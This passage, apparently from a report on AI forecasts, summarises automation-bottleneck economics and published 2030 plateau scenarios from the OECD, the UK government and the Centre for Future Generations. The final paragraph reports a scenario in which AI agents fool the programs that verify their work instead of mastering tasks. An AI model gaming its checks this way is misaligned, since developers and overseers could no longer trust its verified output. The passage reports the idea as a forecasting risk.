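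*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) divides the work of major US industries into tasks and finds that machines' productivity at a task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. The economy therefore gains from automating tasks, but the tasks people still do are weak links that hold back output even as other tasks speed up. Jones and Tonetti argue that this restrains the growth explosion. Their calculation is preliminary and concerns the whole economy, but the same logic applies to AI research if one step, such as running experiments or finding good data, is hard to automate.

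### Published plateau scenarios

Governments and research institutes have also published scenarios, which describe possible futures without deriving them from equations. The most widely used set is in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its four scenarios are "Progress Stalls", "Progress Slows", "Progress Continues" and "Progress Accelerates". The OECD says the paper contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

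The Northlines, an Indian newspaper, summarises the first scenario, in which the rapid gains of recent years stop and the best systems of 2030 can do little that earlier ones couldn't. These systems quickly complete tasks that would take a person hours, but they still invent facts and need people to give detailed instructions and check the results. Companies go on finding new uses for them. AI's effects on the economy could therefore keep growing after its capabilities plateau.

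The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups its five scenarios by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. In "Slow Burn", the slowdown scenario, AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. The OECD and UK scenarios both treat a slowdown and an acceleration as plausible enough to plan for.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European research institute, gives more specific causes. In its "Plateau" scenario, progress is limited by a "data wall", which is a shortage of text rather than contamination, and AI agents learn to fool the programs that check their work instead of mastering the tasks. Models in the scenario still fail at basic reasoning in 2026. That year's mathematics results contradict this, but the same mechanism could still cause a plateau later. Agents that fool their verifiers threaten the explosion forecasts more than a data wall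 does, because developers rely on verified output to replace scarce human data.
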